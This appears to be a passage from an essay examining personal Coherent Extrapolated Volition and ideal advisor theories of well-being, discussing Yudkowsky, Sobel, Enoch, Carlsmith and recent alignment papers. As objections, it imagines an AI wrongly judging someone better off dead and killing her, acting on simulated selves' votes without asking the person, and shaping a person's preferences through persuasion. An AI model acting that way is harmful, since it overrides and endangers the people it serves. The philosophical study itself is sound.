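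Another commenter quoted *The Hydrogen Sonata*, a novel by Iain M. Banks, in which advanced civilizations face this question whenever they simulate a society in enough detail to predict it. Most consider switching off such a simulation something like genocide, so they either avoid creating simulated people or plan from the start to leave the simulation running indefinitely.

### Judging lives by present values

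Yudkowsky's design is meant to avoid creating these people. It extends his treatment of the bleach case, in which the AI corrects the false beliefs in an abstract model of the person. The result is a consistent set of preferences about the lives the person could have. The AI also keeps an accurate model of the original person, so it can predict how they would react to each life without assuming they would react as a wiser version would. Nobody goes through the lives in turn, so nobody can forget them or be driven mad by the process. Two other commenters also thought that Sobel's objections treat the advisor too much like a human being.

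Yudkowsky suspects that the objection about being better off dead comes from the way people judge gains and losses. According to prospect theory, from behavioural economics, people judge an outcome against their current position, and a loss hurts roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose an advisor's own life rates 100 and an ordinary life rates 60. The advisor sees the ordinary life as a loss of 40, which hurts about as much as a gain of 80 to 100 would please. Someone whose own life rates 50 would see the same ordinary life as a gain of 10.

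Experimenters can use this habit to get people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An AI that needs consistent preferences would therefore have to remove the habit anyway, so Yudkowsky doesn't think he is adding a rule just to answer Sobel. The resulting advisor would no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss, and would correctly predict that the actual person would experience improvements as large gains.

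This is a good reply if contrast is the whole problem, and the comparison with life after an accident suggests that contrast is a large part of it. But consistency alone does not guarantee the right answer, since an advisor could consistently rank every ordinary human life below death. Yudkowsky's design rules this out because the AI starts from the person's present values, and most people value their lives more than that.

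Another commenter thought that an advisor with such a wonderful existence would recommend raising the actual person to its own level rather than death. The commenter argued that this must be possible because the AI has already done it to create the advisor. However, improving a simulated mind doesn't prove that anyone can safely do the same to a living brain. The advice also leaves the bias in place, so if nobody could raise the person, the advisor might still think them better off dead.

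Yudkowsky uses the example of heroin addiction to question the idea that you must live a life to judge it correctly. If he became an addict, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want the AI to treat that future craving as a reason to give him heroin now. He would rather the AI evaluate possible futures by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have.

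In Pettigrew's terms, this comes close to giving the present self all the weight. Aneri would choose conservation by 5 to 3, unless she already cares a lot about her future self getting what she wants. Another of his cases supports Yudkowsky. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love that child so much that she will be glad she didn't, but her future gladness seems a poor reason not to wait.

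Still, the heroin example shows only that living a life can spoil someone's judgement of it, which is compatible with Sobel's claim that some lives cannot be judged properly without living them. A blunt person who sees no point in empathy may have no present value that favours becoming more sympathetic, even if they would be much better off for it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same difficulty for AI systems that learn from people whose moral preferences shift. Deciding which changes should count requires understanding why the person changed.

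Yudkowsky admits that he has only moved this difficulty. The AI still has to model people's care for their future selves without giving every powerful future desire the force it would have for the person who felt it, and he doesn't say how to do this.

Yudkowsky replies only briefly to the objection about too many voices. His 2004 essay had already proposed looking at a spread of possible outcomes, and he thinks the number of voices is limited only by how many the available hardware can model. More hardware would let the AI model more selves, but the AI would still need a way to combine what they want. Yudkowsky recommends Bostrom's parliament for this as the best model anyone has offered, which puts him close to Muehlhauser and Williamson on this objection.

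He also leaves some basic parts of his design unsolved. He doubts that correcting a few beliefs and running the model forward would be enough to produce consistent preferences, and he doesn't know how an AI could judge conscious experiences without having any itself. He compares this to trying to "model things getting wet without modeling any water". If an AI can't do this, his design may create minds that matter morally, just as the parliament would.

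## Does extrapolation discover a person's good or define it?

Both designs could be wrong about what is good for Susan. Muehlhauser and Williamson can accept this because they treat personal CEV as epistemic, a technique to help an AI learn what is good for a person with reasonable but not necessarily perfect accuracy. The AI would use this knowledge to decide what sort of superintelligence to create, and the process succeeds if people end up with what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". Muehlhauser and Williamson call ideal advisor theories, by contrast, metaphysical or linguistic, because such theories state what it is for something to be good for a person.

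### A method may err

Suppose Susan could lead a thousand different lives, and a procedure ranks her fourth-best life first. If the procedure is a method of finding her a good life, it has done very well, despite the small mistake. If it defines her good, it can't make this mistake, because whichever life it ranks first is the best one. But if it ranks a plainly miserable life first, the definition must be false, whereas a method could still be useful if it occasionally gave a bad result.

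Muehlhauser and Williamson apply this to their parliament. They say its members' mistakes about their own lives "might be fatal" to a metaphysical account. How much those mistakes matter for Personal CEV depends on whether the members together know enough to produce a Nice Place to Live.

How much the distinction helps also depends on how bad the mistakes are. An AI that slightly overrates travel does Susan little harm, but one that wrongly concludes she would be better off dead might kill her. The distinction therefore helps least with the "better off dead" objection, which the parliament also fails to answer.

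Other objections count against extrapolation only as a method for discovering a person's good. A definition of Susan's good could be correct even if nobody could work out what it implies for her. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, a 2025 article, defends such theories against the objection that reconstructing people's informed preferences is unfeasible, while allowing that they face significant practical challenges. The designer of an AI has to deal with those challenges, even though a philosopher can leave them to someone else.

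Before the post appeared, Muehlhauser asked Gwern Branwen, a LessWrong writer, to look into Sobel's 1994 article. Branwen restated it as a numbered argument and concluded that it depends on the premise that whoever judges the lives must never err. Without that premise, an advisor with amnesia may sometimes contradict themselves, and one who remembers everything may misjudge a first kiss, but either could still give useful advice.

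Branwen also argued that this premise would defeat any moral system. According to Rice's theorem, from computer science, if a property concerns what programs compute, and only some programs have it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. If we treat possible lives as programs, no advisor could recognize the good ones in every case. But a utilitarian would have the same problem with a bomb that will destroy a planet if a certain program ever halts, because they might be unable to work out whether it will.

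This example shows that people may fail to find out what a moral theory requires without the theory being wrong. The program either halts or it doesn't, and that settles whether the bomb will go off. On an ideal advisor theory, what is good for Susan depends only on what her advisor wants for her. The advisor can't be wrong about her good, so Sobel doesn't have to add a premise that the advisor never errs. Branwen's argument is a good defence of CEV as a method, but not of the theories Sobel was criticizing.

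One reader answered Sobel by imagining two people who each live for a day. Alice spends it reading a good book, while angry baboons beat Bob up. Surely, the reader argued, we can judge that Alice's life is better. Branwen replied that recognizing that one simple program halts doesn't let us tell whether every program halts. That is true, but an AI only has to compare the lives Susan could actually lead.

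A commenter under Muehlhauser and Williamson's post thought they were wrong to demand unambiguous answers from a definition. A theory of what makes something a heap of sand should be vague, because heaps are vague, and a theory of a person's good might be vague too. A decision procedure, however, may need to return a definite answer. The commenter's correction is fair, but it concerns precision rather than accuracy. A vague theory may leave two similar lives unranked, but it is still wrong if it ranks a miserable life first. Yudkowsky's AI may also give no answer when the extrapolation is too chaotic. But if Susan has to accept or refuse a job by Friday, giving her no answer will affect her too.

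### What would the method be wrong about?

The philosopher David Enoch (2005) uses the example of a watch in *Why idealize?*. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would also be right, and you would no longer have this reason to charge it.

Similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's desires if those desires are evidence of a good that doesn't depend on them. But many defenders of full-information accounts say that informed desires are what make something good. Enoch argued that these defenders then have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones, even though relying on actual desires gives the wrong answer about the bleach.

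Defenders of ideal advisor theories could reply that informed desires give better answers, but Enoch thought a theory needs a further reason in its favour, since many theories could give the same answers. The philosopher David Lewis had pointed out that when we're unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch took this to show that people already believe in an independent good and want to see it more clearly. He exempted philosophers who think our ordinary idea of value is confused and offer a replacement. As Sobel notes, many leading defenders of ideal advisor theories, including Railton, present them as replacements of this kind, so Enoch's conclusion is narrower than it first appears.

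A reader who quoted the watch passage on LessWrong was unsure how relevant it was to CEV. The passage supports describing Personal CEV as a method, since it makes sense to improve a method when there is something to find out. But if Personal CEV discovers Susan's good, something else must determine what her good is, and Muehlhauser and Williamson don't say what. If nothing else does, they can't explain what it would mean for the parliament to make a mistake, yet their defence depends on saying that it may make mistakes.

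Muehlhauser and Williamson could say that Susan's good is what an ideal advisor would want for her, and that the parliament estimates this. But Sobel's and Rosati's objections are reasons to doubt that a suitable advisor exists. Muehlhauser and Williamson could instead say that her good consists of pleasure, or of things like friendship and knowledge. The parliament could then be mistaken about her good, but the AI might do better to look for those things directly than to hold a vote among simulated versions of Susan.

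Muehlhauser and Williamson could instead leave the question open. People built useful thermometers before physicists could explain what temperature is, and they could test the thermometers in easy cases, such as melting ice. Personal CEV can likewise be tested on easy cases, such as whether a person should drink bleach. Leaving the question open is probably their best answer, and it suits an aim as loose as a Nice Place to Live. But we can't tell from agreement about bleach whether the parliament is right to prefer travel to a settled life.

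### Sobel's ice-cream test

Sobel answered Enoch in 2009, defending the kind of theory he had criticized in 1994. He agreed that idealizing a person's desires should help them see facts that already exist, but said these can be facts about what their options would be like. In his example, a woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, but if she knew what it would really be like, her desires would be about the actual option.

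Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and change the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always affect the same flavour. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win, or thinking that the person's favourite is independent of what they like. This is a good reply to Enoch because it gives a reason to improve the test's conditions even if the person's own preference settles the result.

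Sobel's reply also helps CEV where the AI corrects a person's beliefs. Fred was wrong about which box held the diamond, and an AI could likewise be wrong about what a life would be like for Susan. That would be a mistake whatever her good is. But Sobel's reply doesn't justify everything in Yudkowsky's definition. Fred might foresee exactly what murdering Steve would be like and still want to do it. Removing his hatred would change Fred himself, and an accurate forecast can't show whether that change is an improvement.

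The reply also depends on an advisor being able to have a "perfect forecast" of every life open to them, which Sobel had doubted in 1994. He says that the point of idealizing is to provide such a forecast, a phrase he takes from Sidgwick, and that an idealization loses this justification if it can't. In a footnote, he recalls that Velleman, Rosati and Loeb had shared his doubt. Amnesia would have to let an advisor who had just lived one whole life experience the next one properly, as cleansing the palate does for flavours, and Sobel's earlier objections give reasons to think it might fail.

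Sobel has since become less sure that these objections are fatal. He reprinted the article in his 2016 collection, *From Valuing to Value*, with a postscript that Bramble describes in a review. Sobel now thinks it might be enough to compare possible futures in pairs, without comparing every life with every other, so that nobody has to hold all of them in mind at once. He mentioned this idea in a 1994 footnote but now finds it more promising. He also considers judging each life separately by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has within it, so that a life might score, for example, 74 per cent.

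Bramble doubts that comparing pairs would produce a reasonably detailed ranking, or that people can have well-informed preferences about their own life if they know little about the alternatives. There is also a risk that if different advisors judge different pairs, their preferences may form a circle, as votes in a parliament can, and leave Susan with no best life. Scoring lives separately would favour people who want very little, so Susan might score 95 per cent if she no longer hoped for anything beyond a warm room. Still, either method would be much easier for an AI than the amnesia model, and the AI could calculate a percentage without simulating a parliament.

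### A target that a machine could approximate

Yudkowsky wants a definition that a computer can at least approximate, as it can approximate perfect chess once programmers have defined winning. He likes ideal advisor theories because they seem to offer one. They suggest giving a person's decision process more true information and running it for longer. He likes Bostrom's parliament for a similar reason, and not so much because it sounds plausible as an ultimate theory of ethics.

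A chess program can make mistakes because the rules of chess determine what counts as winning, regardless of what the program calculates. CEV needs a similarly independent standard. Arbital's account of extrapolated volition defines what is right as the result of extrapolating a person's present way of making decisions. Nobody has enough computing power to work out that result fully, so people can be wrong about it.

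Arbital compares this to counting six apples on a table. You can miscount them, and taking a pill that makes you see seven doesn't add an apple. Similarly, a pill that made you want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because what is right depends on the extrapolation of your actual mind, without the pill.

The account is about what is right, but it could be adapted to non-moral good. Susan's good would then be defined as whatever her full extrapolation would choose for her. An AI would try to discover that good by approximating the extrapolation, and it would be mistaken if its approximation gave a different result. This gives Muehlhauser and Williamson the standard they need, but only by making CEV's target the definition of her good after all. Arbital lists the ideal advisor theories of Harsanyi and Railton among its closest academic relatives. Arbital also describes CEV as "the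 literally optimal or ideal or normative thing to do" with a superintelligence, if its designers can trust themselves to align it perfectly. That is a much stronger claim than calling CEV a fairly accurate method.

### Which extrapolation?

There are many ways to extrapolate a person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had been inclined to accept that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealized version of them would value, but he came to think that an idealized version's values can't provide the authoritative standard some people hope for.

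Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, whose instruction to maximize paperclips is stored in a particular part of its program. We could make Clippy smarter and better informed, then check that the instruction was still there. Humans have no such place for their values, and their beliefs, desires and habits are mixed together. If a person's values are whatever the extrapolation produces, we can't use those values to check whether the extrapolation went well.

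Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or obvious errors of logic. You are an altruist, and you know it would change your mind too. Should your extrapolated self read it? You may now consider the book brainwashing, but after reading it you would think it had shown you a better way to live. If there were an independent truth about value, it would settle the question. Otherwise, we need a rule for deciding which influences to allow.

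We could choose the rule for idealizing your attitudes by consulting your present ones, but they may conflict, and we would have no way to correct them if they favoured a bad rule. Consulting your idealized attitudes is circular, because we would first need a rule for idealizing them. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. The extrapolated self's approval of the process that produced it isn't enough, since successful brainwashing might have the same effect. Arbital's account has this difficulty too, because it appeals to the distinctions we would endorse to exclude influences that merely hack a person's brain, such as rotating spiral patterns.

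Carlsmith also worries that the result may be indeterminate, because reading the same books in a different order could leave someone with different values. But different extrapolations may agree on some things. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant imagined an AI consulting a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The copies would live comfortably together until a large majority agreed on a plan for the universe. Small differences at the start might lead to a very different plan, but the participant would be happy with one chosen at random from those such procedures might produce. This is a good argument that a method can be useful without identifying a single best answer, though it relies on our present judgement that most of the plans would be good.

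Carlsmith's last worry is that these theories make people too passive. Suppose you should do whatever you would do if you had full information. If you already had it and were wondering what to do, this rule wouldn't help, because what you would do is what you are trying to decide. You would have to choose. Carlsmith thinks people partly create their values through such choices, and may reject what an idealized self wants. When a friend was upset that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply refuse to follow that self. On this view, extrapolation can discover what Susan's possible selves would want, but she decides how much authority to give them. An AI that acted on their vote without asking her would be making that decision for her.

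### Recent proposals for AI

An AI might also change the values it is trying to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so an AI that aims to satisfy those preferences also helps create them. If it persuades Susan to want a settled life and then arranges one for her, it satisfies her preferences but may not have discovered anything about her good. It would be like Enoch's imaginary watch, which determines what time it is.

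*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes that language models help users reflect on their values, because preferences are rarely "pre-defined artifacts waiting to be extracted". This lets Susan do some of the extrapolation herself, which partly answers Carlsmith's worry about passivity. But the model's questions might influence her, and she still won't know what a life she hasn't lived is like.

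Other critics doubt that there is a single goal to find, although they write mainly about humanity as a whole. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that CEV is a useful way to think about alignment and calls it perhaps the most perfect form of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner, but doesn't assume that extrapolating human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint. It recommends that many people and organizations pursue different, more immediate goals.

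Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want standards that don't depend on people's approval. They argue that even coherent human preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. They want AI to aim at competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would test it against outside evidence, such as whether its forecasts come true, so that it can be shown to be wrong. But Kazeev and Phan defend these standards partly as what people want from AI when they reflect, which itself appeals to idealized preferences. They also leave the choice of goals to the user. Their tests could show whether Susan's plan to open a bakery would succeed, but not whether running a bakery would be good for her.
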